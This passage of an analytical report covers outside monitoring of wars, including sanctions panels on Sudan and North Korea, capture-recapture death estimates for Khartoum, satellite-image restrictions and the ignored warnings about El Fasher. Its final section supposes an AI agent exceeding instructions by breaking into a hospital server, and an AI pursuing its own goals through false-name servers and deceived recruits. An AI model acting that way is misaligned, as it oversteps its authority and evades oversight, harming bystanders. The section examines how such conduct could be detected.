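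Reuters journalists obtained a draft of the third Sudan report in July 2026. In the draft, the panel found that Boeing 727s had carried mercenaries, weapons and drones for the RSF, according to *Exclusive-Boeings identified in Reuters report carried weapons for Sudanese paramilitary* (Lewis, Levinson and Dziadosz, 2026). Reuters had linked the planes to a US military contractor's business network before the panel established what they carried. The planes flew through Chad to RSF-held Darfur, and steps were allegedly taken to avoid flight tracking, according to *UN Experts Expose RSF Logistical Network* (2026). The panel also judged it credible that a company based in the UAE had hired as many as 2,000 Colombians, who backed the RSF when it attacked El Fasher.

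The report was due to be published in September. In October Britain was still calling for its publication, and Amjad Farid, an adviser to Sudan's army-led government, said pressure from the UAE had blocked it since 13 July, allAfrica reported. Farid speaks for one side in the war, and the UAE no longer has a seat on the Council, so it would have needed a member to object on its behalf. But the report was evidently delayed, and its section on Emirati support for the RSF gives the UAE an obvious reason to want it to remain unpublished.

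Another UN body was able to publish similar conclusions. On 3 September 2026 the UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan, which does not answer to the Security Council, reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that a transnational network had supplied the RSF with weapons, training and foreign personnel. According to *UN report details foreign networks fueling war in Sudan* (Mcneil, 2026), the mission found that people and companies linked to the UAE had played a significant role. Unlike a panel, the mission can't recommend names to a sanctions committee, but no committee member could delay its report.

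### North Korea's thefts and hidden programmers

Unlike a collapsed state, North Korea has a government that controls the country very tightly. But it admits almost no investigators, so outsiders have a similar problem monitoring the country. Investigators have made progress on its cybercrime because most of the evidence is in other countries.

The UN's North Korea panel, set up in 2009, had eight experts. In its last published report, in March 2024, it said it was investigating 58 suspected cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. Most cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every transfer, so anyone can follow stolen coins from one address to the next. The record doesn't name the owners, but investigators can identify the thieves when they mix the proceeds with coins from an earlier theft, reuse malware, or cash out at an exchange that records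 its customers' identities.

The thefts have continued. North Korean hackers stole $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion between January and September 2025, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The United States later raised the 2025 total to more than $2 billion (Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026)). The increase over 2024 is due to one theft in February 2025, when hackers took $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit. Without it, the 2025 total would have been a little over half the 2024 total.

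North Korea also earns money from programmers who hide their nationality. A programmer in China, for example, applies for a remote job using a stolen American identity. The employer posts a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid accomplice connects it and installs remote-control software. The programmer works through that laptop, so the connection appears to come from an American home. Intermediaries pass on the salary. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for keeping many such laptops running in a house. She had helped the workers get jobs at more than 300 companies.

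The UN panel reported one government's estimate that about 4,000 such workers, 3,000 of them abroad, earned between $250 million and $600 million a year. That is roughly $62,000 to $150,000 each, which is believable for programmers who often hold several jobs at once. But the panel couldn't count the workers itself, and the government may have based its estimate on the minority whom employers or police had caught.

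### A veto and a replacement

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel. Thirteen Security Council members voted for renewal and China abstained. The sanctions remained in force, but the panel closed at the end of April. Russia argued that the sanctions were outdated and should have a time limit. It also had a more immediate motive, because the panel had been investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia. In the panel's final weeks, members inspected debris in Kharkiv, Ukraine, and concluded that it came from a North Korean missile.

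Russia had ended the UN's sanctions panel on Mali in the same way in August 2023. Several other teams are still at work, though some have only short extensions:

| Team | Status |
|---|---|
| Sudan | Mandate runs to 11 January 2027 |
| Yemen | Mandate runs to 15 December 2026 |
| Libya | Active, with an interim report due in December 2026 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Mandate runs to 1 August 2027 |
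| Afghanistan (Taliban sanctions) | Mandate runs to February 2027 |
| North Korea | Ended April 2024 |
| Mali | Ended August 2023 |

The Council unanimously renewed the Congo team's mandate (United Nations, 2026, *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2825 (2026), Security Council Extends Sanctions Regime*). Its members disagreed more about Sudan. The United States wanted to extend the arms embargo from Darfur to the whole country, but Russia opposed this and other members preferred a simple renewal. The Council settled for two short extensions, the second of which expires on 11 December 2026 (Boechat, 2026, *UN extends Sudan sanctions to December*).

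Eleven states formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 to replace the North Korea panel. The members are the United States, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The MSMT's 138-page second report, published on 22 October 2025, covers cyber theft and IT workers. It draws on information from governments, private security companies and public sources, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025).

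| | UN panel | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Security Council resolution | Agreement among 11 states |
| Members | Eight experts, including one Russian and one Chinese | Governments that all support pressure on North Korea |
| Requests for information | Council urged every UN member to cooperate | Other states can ignore them |
| How opponents can stop it | Delay a report, or veto the mandate | No veto |

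The UN panel had more legitimacy than the MSMT. A finding that Russian and Chinese experts had signed was hard to dismiss as American propaganda, although disagreements among the experts could weaken the wording. The MSMT has tried to reach a wider audience, and a US official briefed UN member states on its second report, according to VOA's *Protecting the US from DPRK Cyber Crimes*. But every participant is an American partner, which gives governments that trade with North Korea an easy excuse to disregard the findings.

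Whether the MSMT has better access than the UN panel did depends on where the evidence is. For cyber theft, its access is probably at least as good, because many of the victims, exchanges and security companies are in the participating countries or work closely with them. Its access is worse when the evidence is at a Chinese bank or a Russian port. The UN panel could at least send China or Russia a formal question and publish the reply, or note that none had come.

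## Combining observers to estimate what all of them miss

No outside observer records everything, but researchers can sometimes estimate how much several observers have all missed by checking how much their records overlap. The method is called capture-recapture because it began as a way to count animals. A biologist catches some fish, tags them and puts them back, then fishes again and counts how many of the second catch have tags. Jewell, Spagat and Jewell, in *Capture-Recapture Estimation of War Deaths*, describe how researchers have applied the method to wars in Guatemala, Kosovo, Peru and elsewhere, using lists of names instead of catches.

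### Two lists of the dead

Suppose a clinic in a besieged town lists 40 people who were killed, a mosque lists 30, and 12 names are on both lists. The clinic has listed 12 of the mosque's 30, or 40 per cent. If it also caught 40 per cent of the dead whom the mosque missed, then its 40 names are 40 per cent of the total, which must be 100. For lists of n₁ and n₂ names with m in common:

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

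The two lists name 58 different people, so about 42 of the dead are on neither.

*Multiple Systems Estimation*, a guide by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), lists four assumptions behind this formula: nobody joins or leaves the group being counted, researchers match the names correctly, everyone has the same chance of appearing on a given list, and appearing on one list doesn't change the chance of appearing on the other. In war, at least the last two are usually false.

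### When both lists miss the same people

Imagine 200 deaths, half in a town with phone service and half in villages without it. Two groups compile lists independently, and each finds 60 of the dead in the town but only 10 in the villages. On average, 36 townspeople and one villager will be on both lists. Each list has 70 names, and they share 37:

70 × 70 / 37 ≈ 132

That estimate is better than the 103 names on the lists, but it misses a third of the dead. The lists overlap heavily because the same people were easy for both groups to find, and the more the lists overlap, the fewer missing people the formula estimates. The estimate can also be too high. Jewell and colleagues give the example of one list of Sunni dead and another of Shiite dead. The two would share almost no names, so the estimate would be far too high even if the lists were complete.

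One remedy is to make a separate estimate for each place. In the example, this gives 60 × 60 / 36 = 100 for the town and 10 × 10 / 1 = 100 for the villages, both correct. But the village estimate depends on a single shared name. If a clerk misspelled that name and nobody noticed the match, the formula would divide by zero.

A third list helps when researchers don't know which groups to separate. If a third group found the same shares of the dead, the second list would include 59 per cent of the people on both the first and third lists, but only 46 per cent of those on the first and not the third. Those shares would be equal if the lists were independent, so the difference reveals a problem that two lists alone would hide. Researchers can then use a formula that allows for links between pairs of lists:

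on no list ≈ (A only × B only × C only × all three) / (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)

For the 200 deaths, this raises the estimate from 132 to about 154. It is still too low because the formula assumes that any two lists are linked in the same way among people on the third list as among people missing from it. Nobody can check that assumption from the lists alone.

The links can change the estimate a great deal. Jewell and colleagues applied the two-list formula to each pair of three lists from Peru's internal conflict, estimating separately for each perpetrator. The three pairs gave estimates of 14,000, 56,000 and 99,000 deaths. The published estimate from all three lists was 69,280.

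### Deaths in Khartoum State

Dahab and colleagues used three lists to estimate deaths in Khartoum State from 15 April 2023 to 4 June 2024. Two lists came from surveys that asked adults about people they knew who had died in Sudan, one circulated publicly on social media and the other through private networks. The third came from obituaries on about 150 social media pages. Only 417 people answered the surveys, but many reported several deaths.

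Matching the records was difficult because Sudanese names are usually a chain of forefathers' names, and a few names, such as Mohamed and Ahmed, are very common. The researchers scored each possible match from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (certain), using details such as name, age, occupation and place of death, and checked the scores by hand. They then ran the analysis 1,000 times, each time randomly accepting or rejecting the uncertain matches with a probability estimated for each score.

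They also fitted several models with different assumptions about how the lists were linked. They discarded any model that implied more than 100 unlisted deaths for every listed one, and averaged the rest, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better.

| Cause of death | Estimated deaths | 95% interval | Share on none of the three lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 61,202 | 22,286–209,151 | 95% |
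| Violence | 26,024 | 12,571–58,704 | 93% |

The intervals are wide because the estimate depends on people who appear on more than one list, and few did. Under the researchers' preferred matching rules, the three lists had 2,903 entries for Khartoum State, covering 2,718 people, so at most 185 people were on more than one list.

A few wrong matches could change the estimate substantially. Missed matches make an estimate too high and false matches make it too low, as *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of deaths in Yemen, explains. When Dahab and colleagues tried the most extreme matching rules, the total for Khartoum ranged from 21,000 to 211,000. Under the rules they considered plausible, the total was fairly stable, but violent deaths ranged from about 7,000 to 26,000. Their main estimate of violent deaths is at the top of that range, which weakens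 the widely repeated finding that violence killed more people in Khartoum alone than ACLED had recorded in all of Sudan.

The total of 61,202 also includes people who would have died without a war. It implies 9.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year, compared with a UN projection of 6.5 for the whole country before the war. At the lower rate, about 41,000 people would have died. The interval for the wartime rate runs from 3.5 to 33.1, so the total alone doesn't prove that the death rate rose, but the number of violent deaths makes it very likely.

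Some of the errors probably make the estimate too low. Children under 15 made up only 1.6 to 5 per cent of the names on each list, which the researchers call implausibly low. If families rarely report children's deaths to anyone, all three lists will miss the same children.

### Later versions and criticism

The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) announced the first version in November 2024, and *The Lancet Global Health* published the final one in September 2025. The main estimates hardly changed. The protocol, LSHTM's *Estimating conflict-attributable mortality in Sudan*, included plans for a fourth list from the records of Sudanese civil society groups, which would have given the researchers another way to check how the lists were linked.

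ACLED has responded that its figures are a conservative minimum, and that they are lower mainly because they leave out deaths from hunger, disease and other indirect effects of war. That explains the gap with the total of 61,202 but not the gap with the 26,024 violent deaths. ACLED also says that it needs a report of a specific incident, and that blackouts and insecurity kept many incidents from being reported. These reasons better explain the second gap.

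A more technical criticism concerns the averaging. In *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026) object to the same practice in a study of deaths in Gaza. Models that assume different links between lists contradict one another, so at most one can be right, and their average may be wrong. Their analysis of the Gaza lists gave 59,441 deaths from injuries by the end of June 2024, compared with 64,260 in the original study. The results are fairly close, probably because so many people in Gaza, 3,650, were on more than one list. In Khartoum at most 185 people were, so the choice of method could matter much more there.

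The best evidence that the method can work comes from Kosovo. In 2002, Patrick Ball and colleagues used 4,400 documented deaths to estimate that 10,356 Kosovar Albanian civilians had been killed between March and June 1999. In 2011, after more than a decade of collecting records, the Humanitarian Law Centre Kosovo reported about 14,000 deaths and disappearances for 1998 and 1999, most of them from those same months. A later part of HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation* presents the later count as confirmation of the estimate. The comparison is encouraging, but HRDAG was assessing its own work, and the later count includes some military deaths.

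Estimates from the Kosovo lists also depend heavily on the assumptions. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, estimated 9,691 deaths by assuming that two of the four lists were independent, and 16,941 by using the usual assumption about all four. They preferred the lower figure because they knew how the organizations had compiled those two lists. They argue that researchers who can't justify any assumption for their data shouldn't publish an estimate. Jewell and colleagues suggest publishing a lower bound instead, which may be all a war crimes prosecutor needs.

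### Failures that observers share

Observers, like lists, can all miss the same things. When the phone and internet networks in a region fail, witnesses can't upload videos, local monitors can't report attacks to event datasets, phone companies have no calls to log, and aid agencies can't phone recipients, although satellites can still take pictures. The ratings below are rough judgements of how badly each problem would affect each observer.

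| Observer | Blackout | Cloud | Denied access | Lost funding | No local partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite analysts | Some | Severe | Little | Severe | Some |
| Video verifiers | Severe | Little | Some | Some | Some |
| Event datasets | Severe | Little | Some | Severe | Severe |
| Internet measurement | Little | Little | Little | Severe | Little |
| Foreign cyber teams | Severe | Little | Some | Severe | Some |
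| Phone and platform data | Severe | Little | Little | Severe | Some |
| Aid monitors | Some | Little | Severe | Severe | Severe |
| Sanctions panels | Some | Little | Some | Severe | Some |
| Mortality researchers | Severe | Little | Some | Severe | Severe |

Internet measurement projects do well in a blackout only because they look for blackouts. The satellite analysts' rating for cloud cover applies to optical images, not radar.

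Blackouts also distort capture-recapture. People who die while the networks are down are less likely to appear on any list, so the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. The Khartoum researchers were collecting names when Sudan's main networks failed in February 2024, and they thank a Sudanese youth network for helping when they lost contact with the country. They included the month of death in their models to try to correct for changes in reporting, but this can't correct much for months with few recorded deaths.

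Observers that share no data can still depend on the same funder. The Yale lab worked for a US State Department programme until January 2024. Raymond testified that it then declined further funding so that it could issue warnings independently. LSHTM lists two US government agencies among the funders of the Khartoum study. A single US government budget decision could have weakened both the satellite lab and the mortality study.

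### Five observers with one source

Suppose five organizations all rely on the same doctor for news from a town. There is a 50 per cent chance that she can get word out about an attack, and if she does, each organization has a 90 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that an attack goes unreported is:

One organization: 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

Five organizations with the same doctor: 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.1⁵) ≈ 0.50

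Five organizations with separate, equally reliable sources: 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05

The four extra organizations make almost no difference if they all depend on the doctor. A satellite lab that doesn't need her would help much more. Even if it had only a 40 per cent chance of noticing the attack, it would reduce the chance of a complete miss from 50 to 30 per cent.

Readers of published figures can find it hard to tell when observers share a source. Health Policy Watch's *Disease, Hunger Drive ‘Invisible’ Death Toll in Sudan War* attributes a count of 20,178 violent deaths in Sudan to the United Nations, but the number came from ACLED. *Civilian casualties*, from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), cites both ACLED and the Khartoum study. A reader who found similar figures in all these places might think that four organizations had counted the dead instead of two.

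The same thing has happened with the disputed toll of 60,000 in El Fasher. The event dataset UCDP also gives 60,000, but its estimate draws directly on the Yale lab's, according to allAfrica's *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (2026), which UCDP's director co-wrote. The article adds that Sudanese media, aid groups and UN agencies independently corroborate the figure. But Raymond lists Sudanese journalists' reports and UN figures among the evidence for the Yale estimate, so some of this corroboration may come from the same material. UCDP indicates its doubts by also publishing a high estimate of 75,000 and a much lower minimum.

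Lists of names can share sources too. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan*, an earlier study by some of the Khartoum researchers, used three lists of dead protesters, two of which drew on social media. The researchers could partly allow for this in their models, but they warned that all three lists might have missed deaths in smaller towns.

### Events that nobody lists

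Capture-recapture can estimate how many deaths the lists missed by chance, but it can't estimate how many had no chance of being listed. "No statistical cleverness can uncover such deaths," Jewell and colleagues write. The Khartoum surveys, for example, had no questions about missing people, some of whom may have been dead.

If nobody records a kind of event, every list of it is empty, and the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0, which has no answer. An analyst might compare several security companies' records to estimate how many computers in Sudan have undetected infections of a known type of malware, but she would learn nothing about a type that no company has identified. Similarly, if every record of cyberattacks attributes them to criminals or soldiers, comparing the records might show how many attacks went unrecorded, but not how many an AI system had carried out.

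## What keeps observers working and what happens to their warnings

A government far from a war can stop outside observers from watching it. The United States did this several times in 2025 and 2026, and was able to because it buys satellite images, pays investigators and owns a famine warning system. In El Fasher the observers kept working, but the governments they warned did not prevent the massacre.

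### Who controls the images

In March 2025, President Donald Trump paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) then suspended Ukraine's access to its main portal for commercial satellite images that the US government had bought. The agency called the suspension temporary and said it was following the administration's directive. Ukrainian forces lost access on 6 March, a military source told ABC News (Seyler, 2025). Users began to regain access on 12 March, according to *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (Euromaidan Press, 2025).

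The US government had closed a portal but not stopped the satellites from collecting images. Industry sources said their companies could still photograph Ukraine, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025). A customer with its own contract could presumably have kept buying images that week.

The restrictions during the 2026 war with Iran went further, because they also affected journalists and researchers. In March, Planet Labs, a Californian company with more than 200 satellites, delayed new images of the Gulf states and Iraq by four days. A week later it extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran. *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* (The Spokesman-Review) reported that Planet said this was its own decision. On 4 April it began withholding images indefinitely, including those taken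 since 9 March, and told customers that the US government had asked all providers to do so. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reported that Vantor, formerly Maxar, said the government had not contacted it. But Vantor was already limiting who could order or buy images of parts of the region.

In its email, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, Planet described the request as voluntary. US law also allows the government to order licensed operators to stop photographing an area, a power known as shutter control, but a request may be enough. *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026) argues that companies comply because the government is their biggest customer. The companies also had a serious reason of their own, since Iran was attacking US bases and could have used fresh images to choose targets.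 The same restrictions also hid damage caused by US and Israeli strikes.

In early July Planet restored access to images of nearly 800 places in Iran, according to InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026). The images showed wrecked hangars, sunken ships and cratered runways that outsiders had been unable to assess for almost four months. The restored access was either partial or temporary, since on 30 November Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that companies were withholding images of the war at Washington's request. Two days later, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that US officials and members of Congress still feared Iran would use the images for targeting.

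Analysts can study a withheld image later, so a delay harms warnings more than it harms the historical record. The Yale lab kept publishing on Sudan during 2026, so the restrictions evidently did not cut it off from images. But if a two-week delay had applied to Darfur in 2025, the lab would not have seen its first images of the bodies in El Fasher until 9 November.

### Who pays for the watching

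The Conflict Observatory was a US State Department programme that paid outside researchers to document war crimes. Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab had received $6 million since 2022 for its work on Ukraine, which included tracing children Russia had deported. Yale Daily News' *Yale Humanitarian Research Lab resumes work after federal funding halt* (2025) reports that the department suspended the money in late February 2025, then granted a six-week extension to preserve evidence. WORLD's *U.S. defunds search for Ukraine’s children of war* reported that the department confirmed the extension was only for transferring data.

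Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Shutters Research Lab Tracking Stolen Ukrainian Children* (2025) warned that the funding cut might have compromised evidence. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said no data had been lost, and by June the lab had given its files to Ukraine's government and the State Department. The transfer probably protected the existing evidence but didn't fund further collection.

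The lab's Sudan team had moved to private donors in 2024 and no longer depended on this programme, but it was still not secure. In June 2025 Raymond told CNN that the lab had about two weeks of money left and would lay off its staff "across Ukraine and other teams" from 1 July. Individual donors then kept the Ukraine work going, according to the Yale Daily News article *Efforts to find missing Ukrainian children sustained by individual donors*. If the whole lab had closed that July, El Fasher would have lost its most persistent satellite observer less than four months before the city fell.

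The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) had a longer interruption. The US government created it in 1985, after famines in East and West Africa, to forecast where people would need food aid. Its analysts combine crop reports, market prices and satellite images. On 27 January 2025 the contractor that managed FEWS NET received an order to stop work, and the website went offline two days later, according to Eco-Business' *Global hunger monitor faces ‘large gap’ after US aid cuts*.

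The United Nations leads a separate system for classifying hunger, but Michigan Public (2025) reported that Sudan's government had stopped cooperating with it in 2024. Sudan therefore lost one famine monitor while its government was obstructing the other.

FEWS NET (2025) relaunched its website that June and warned that people were probably already dying of hunger in parts of North Darfur and Khartoum. It also promised to fill the data gaps from the months it had missed. That is harder than releasing a withheld photograph, because nobody can go back to weigh children or check sorghum prices in those months.

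By June 2026 the network was publishing forecasts again. FEWS NET's *Food Assistance Outlook Brief* (2026) estimated that 21 to 22 million people in Sudan needed food aid. But updates for Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen stopped that summer. The State Department said on 31 August that they would resume in September, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). The network had published nothing on Gaza since autumn 2025.

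The State Department said that coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and "policy priorities". A lack of need can't explain dropping Somalia, where the UN counted 6.5 million people facing acute food insecurity. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official, suspected that the administration didn't want its own system to document the damage from its aid cuts. His explanation is unproven but plausible, since the United States had cut aid to all three countries and so had a reason to prefer less reporting on them.

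### The warnings about El Fasher

The Yale lab began warning British officials about El Fasher in July 2023, and by that November it considered an assault imminent. Britain mattered because it is the "penholder" on Sudan at the UN Security Council, meaning that it usually drafts the Council's resolutions. Raymond described the main exchanges in his written testimony and at the hearing recorded in the International Development Committee's *UK response to atrocity and conflict prevention* (2026):

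| Date | What the lab told British officials | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | An attack was likely, and peacekeepers had four months to get there | No deployment |
| 15 May 2024 | Phone data linked the RSF to Abu Dhabi | Officials asked whether the lab would publish the data |
| Early 2025 | Zamzam, a large displacement camp near the city, was in urgent danger | Attackers burned part of it in February, and it fell in April |
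| 26 September 2025 | The city was about to fall | It fell a month later |

At the July 2023 briefing, Britain's UN mission asked Raymond what could prevent a massacre. He recommended sending the Rapid Reaction Brigade of the UN peacekeeping mission in neighbouring South Sudan, under a new Security Council mandate. Those troops were already in the region, so they could arrive faster than a newly recruited force. They would have needed aircraft, field hospitals and an agreement with Sudan's government. Raymond acknowledged that the Council members were unlikely to send the brigade, but urged them to plan for it anyway. The lab expected the RSF to approach in the dry season, which was four months away.

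His last warning was a draft diplomatic cable. After the briefing in September 2025, the lab wrote it for a British diplomat at the UN to send to London. It called for plans in case a genocidal massacre occurred. Raymond believes the diplomat sent it but doesn't know.

### The British government's account

British ministers point to their work at the UN. In April 2024 Britain led negotiations on a Security Council statement urging both sides to de-escalate around El Fasher, according to Parallel Parliament (2024). That June it led the Council to adopt Resolution 2736, which demanded that the RSF end the siege. In a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Darfur* (2025), a minister said the Foreign Office's atrocity prevention staff had been assessing the risks in Sudan since April 2023.

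Two days after the RSF took the city, Baroness Chapman, then the minister for Africa, told the committee that prevention seemed "beyond the international community's ability at the moment", according to the UK Parliament transcript. At the June 2026 hearing she rejected the suggestion that Britain had put its relationship with the UAE first, though she had not yet read Raymond's written evidence. She argued that publicly shaming a country can destroy any influence over it. The next day, according to Westminster Brief's *Darfur* (2026), she told the House of Lords that the government had to be honest about the limits of its power.

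The hearing produced testimony but no committee finding. The closest thing to an official finding came from the Independent Commission for Aid Impact, Britain's aid watchdog. According to Champion (2025), in *2025 Speech on Gaza and Sudan*, the commission concluded that in 2024 officials had taken "the least ambitious option" for protecting civilians in Sudan.

Chapman said she could not remember ministers ever choosing less than the most ambitious option on Sudan. But Kate Ferguson, who runs the charity Protection Approaches and also advised the Foreign Office, dated the options paper to about September 2024, a year before Chapman became Africa minister. She also asked whether anyone had put the paper to ministers. Both accounts could be true if officials chose the weakest option before the paper reached a minister.

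### Why the warnings did not lead to more

British officials might have doubted the warnings, believed them but found no acceptable response, or put other interests first.

There was some doubt, at least about timing. Raymond testified that in 2024 the Foreign Office told him to warn that the city was falling only once, when he was sure. The officials had some reason for this, because the lab had called an assault imminent in November 2023 and the city held out for almost two more years. But it is a poor rule for a siege. Suppose the city had a 10 per cent chance of falling in each of 18 months. A warning that it might fall in a given month would be wrong nine times out of ten, yet the chance that it would fall at some point would be:

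1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

An official who loses a little trust after every quiet month will trust the analyst least near the end.

Doubt doesn't explain most of the British response, though. Britain led the negotiations on Resolution 2736, which a government that disbelieved the threat would be unlikely to do. Raymond recalled that the British diplomat at the September 2025 briefing despaired at the lack of options from London, not at the quality of the evidence.

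The lack of an acceptable option explains fairly well why no troops were sent. Chapman told the Lords that the UN Secretary-General had judged a protection force impossible because there was no peace to keep. Ferguson blamed the Foreign Office's culture and its lack of a strategy for preventing atrocities. She also said that the 2024 general election interrupted steps that the minister Andrew Mitchell had begun.

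But some options required no troops. Britain could have announced that mass killing was imminent, named the RSF's foreign backers or threatened them with sanctions. Raymond argued that even threatening their shopping trips to Dubai would have had an effect. His best evidence is a pause in the RSF's assault after the Council adopted Resolution 2736. A confidential source said the UAE had told the RSF's leaders to hold the assault, and the lab saw RSF vehicles stop at about the same time. Tens of thousands of people, perhaps more than 100,000, fled during the pause. The attack resumed once it was clear that nobody would enforce the resolution. Outsiders can't check the source's account, and the RSF might have stopped for its own reasons, but the timing suggests that diplomatic pressure could work.

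Raymond was certain that Britain chose its relationship with the UAE over confronting it for arming the RSF, which the UAE has denied doing. At the May 2024 meeting, he told officials about phones that had been inside RSF headquarters and later turned up in Abu Dhabi. One got there from Addis Ababa in four hours, at a time when no commercial flight served the route. He said officials wanted the lab to publish this because the UAE was threatening Britain with consequences if it spoke out itself, but they did not tell him what the threats were. The lab instead published evidence about weapons, so that it could keep using the phone data to predict attacks.

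The phone data support a link between the RSF and the UAE, but they don't show what British ministers were thinking. Chapman's explanation is also hard to test, because outsiders can't tell whether a government is staying quiet to preserve its influence or to protect trade. She told the Lords that she and the foreign secretary raised arms supplies in every conversation with the UAE. When a bishop asked what Britain had said to the UAE about Colombian mercenaries, a written answer of 24 September 2026 mentioned only "regular conversations".

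On this evidence, doubt was the least important cause. The lack of acceptable options and the relationship with the UAE probably both mattered, and each made the other worse. An official who knows ministers won't confront an ally may stop proposing that they do. Ferguson also thought both problems were real. Deciding which mattered more would require the government's internal papers, which Raymond urged a future inquiry to examine.

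Raymond proposes legal duties like those the United States adopted after the Rwandan genocide, including formal atrocity alerts and a named person who must decide on them. Chapman had no objection in principle to a British law. Such a law might make it harder to ignore a warning quietly. But the lab had also warned the US government through official channels in 2023, and the American procedures did not save El Fasher.

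### A warning that led to food

In 2024 USAID used FEWS NET's forecasts to organize airdrops of food into the Nuba Mountains, in southern Sudan. Colin Thomas-Jensen, then a national security adviser at the agency, told NPR that the agency could use the data to choose the towns and counties where people were hungriest. The forecasts extended six to nine months ahead, so the agency had time to make arrangements with foreign governments. Thomas-Jensen took part in the effort, and his account doesn't establish how many lives the food saved.

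The Yale lab's warnings were also early and named particular places, so those qualities can't explain the difference. FEWS NET was reporting to the agency that had created it, which had a food budget and staff whose job was to send food. The agency could do that without identifying a culprit or confronting an ally. The lab was asking diplomats to stop an army, and no one in London had a clear duty to act.

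Public outrage can also make a government act, but often too late. Chapman told the Lords that Britain was much more active over El Obeid, another threatened Sudanese city, because people had seen the videos that fighters made in El Fasher. The airdrops happened without such outrage, but they depended on USAID, which has since closed, so a similar forecast for the Nuba Mountains would now need to reach someone else with food and aircraft.

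## Could outside observers recognize an AI system at work?

The British officials who were warned about El Fasher at least knew which army was coming. If an AI system were involved in an event in a collapsed state, observers would have to discover that, and then find out whether a person had told it to act.

### Three kinds of involvement

In the simplest case, people choose the goal and use an AI as a tool, though the AI may do most of the work. For example, a hacker asks a model for malware, or a militia uses one to translate intercepted messages.

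An AI agent can also exceed its instructions. An agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running commands or sending emails. A militia might tell an agent to copy files from a rival's ministry, and the agent might break into a foreign hospital's server to reach the ministry's network, even though no person chose to attack the hospital.

Finally, an AI system might pursue a goal that no person gave it and take orders from nobody. It would probably still need people to collect parcels, rent rooms or open bank accounts. It could hire or deceive them, and they might think they were working for an ordinary company. There appears to be no confirmed case of this in a collapsed state, so the column for this case in the table is conjecture.

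| Trace | People using AI as a tool | Agent exceeding its instructions | AI acting for itself | Who might come across it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | A paid account or a rented server | The same account, busier than its owner expects | Servers rented under a false name, stolen accounts, or a few machines in a back room | Model providers and cloud companies; satellite analysts only if the site is large |
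| Network traffic | Attacks on the users' enemies | Attacks on targets the users never chose | Attacks that continue after every known suspect is dead or in prison | Foreign cyber teams and operators of decoy servers |
| Payments | Ordinary bills | Charges that the owner disputes | Cryptocurrency, or wages paid through front companies | Banks, exchanges and sanctions panels |
| Purchases | Parts that suit a known group | Orders that nobody admits placing | Chips, generators or satellite terminals bought through intermediaries | Sanctions panels and manufacturers |
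| Recruitment | A human recruiter with well-written messages | Contractors whom nobody approved | Local people working for an employer they have never met | UN interviewers, if a recruit talks |

An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a militia ordered the intrusion into the hospital's systems, an agent improvised it, or an AI acting for itself carried it out, because the hospital's logs would look much the same in each case. The evidence of who decided what is in the instructions someone gave the model, the model's own records, or the memory of a person who was there.

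An AI system that recruited people would be hard to recognize from its messages, because AI can already do much of the talking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from the company that makes the Claude models, describes a China-based operator who spoke no Arabic but tried to recruit informants in Syria. Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies as they arrived, and the operator offered payment for reports on Uyghur army units. In another case, an Iranian opposition network had an AI agent copy an activist's style from about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and hold live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic could tell, the contacts did not know they were talking to an AI. People directed both operations, but someone receiving the messages could hardly have told whether a human was behind them.

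An AI also doesn't have to run where it acts. Someone in Darfur with a laptop and a smuggled Starlink terminal can use a model in a data center in Virginia. An AI acting for itself could rent servers in Virginia and need nothing in Darfur except the people it paid. A satellite search of Sudan would then have no facility to find. Billing records might not reveal the user either. Anthropic describes criminals who used a stolen access key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organizations, presumably at the key owner's expense.

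### The drone in Libya

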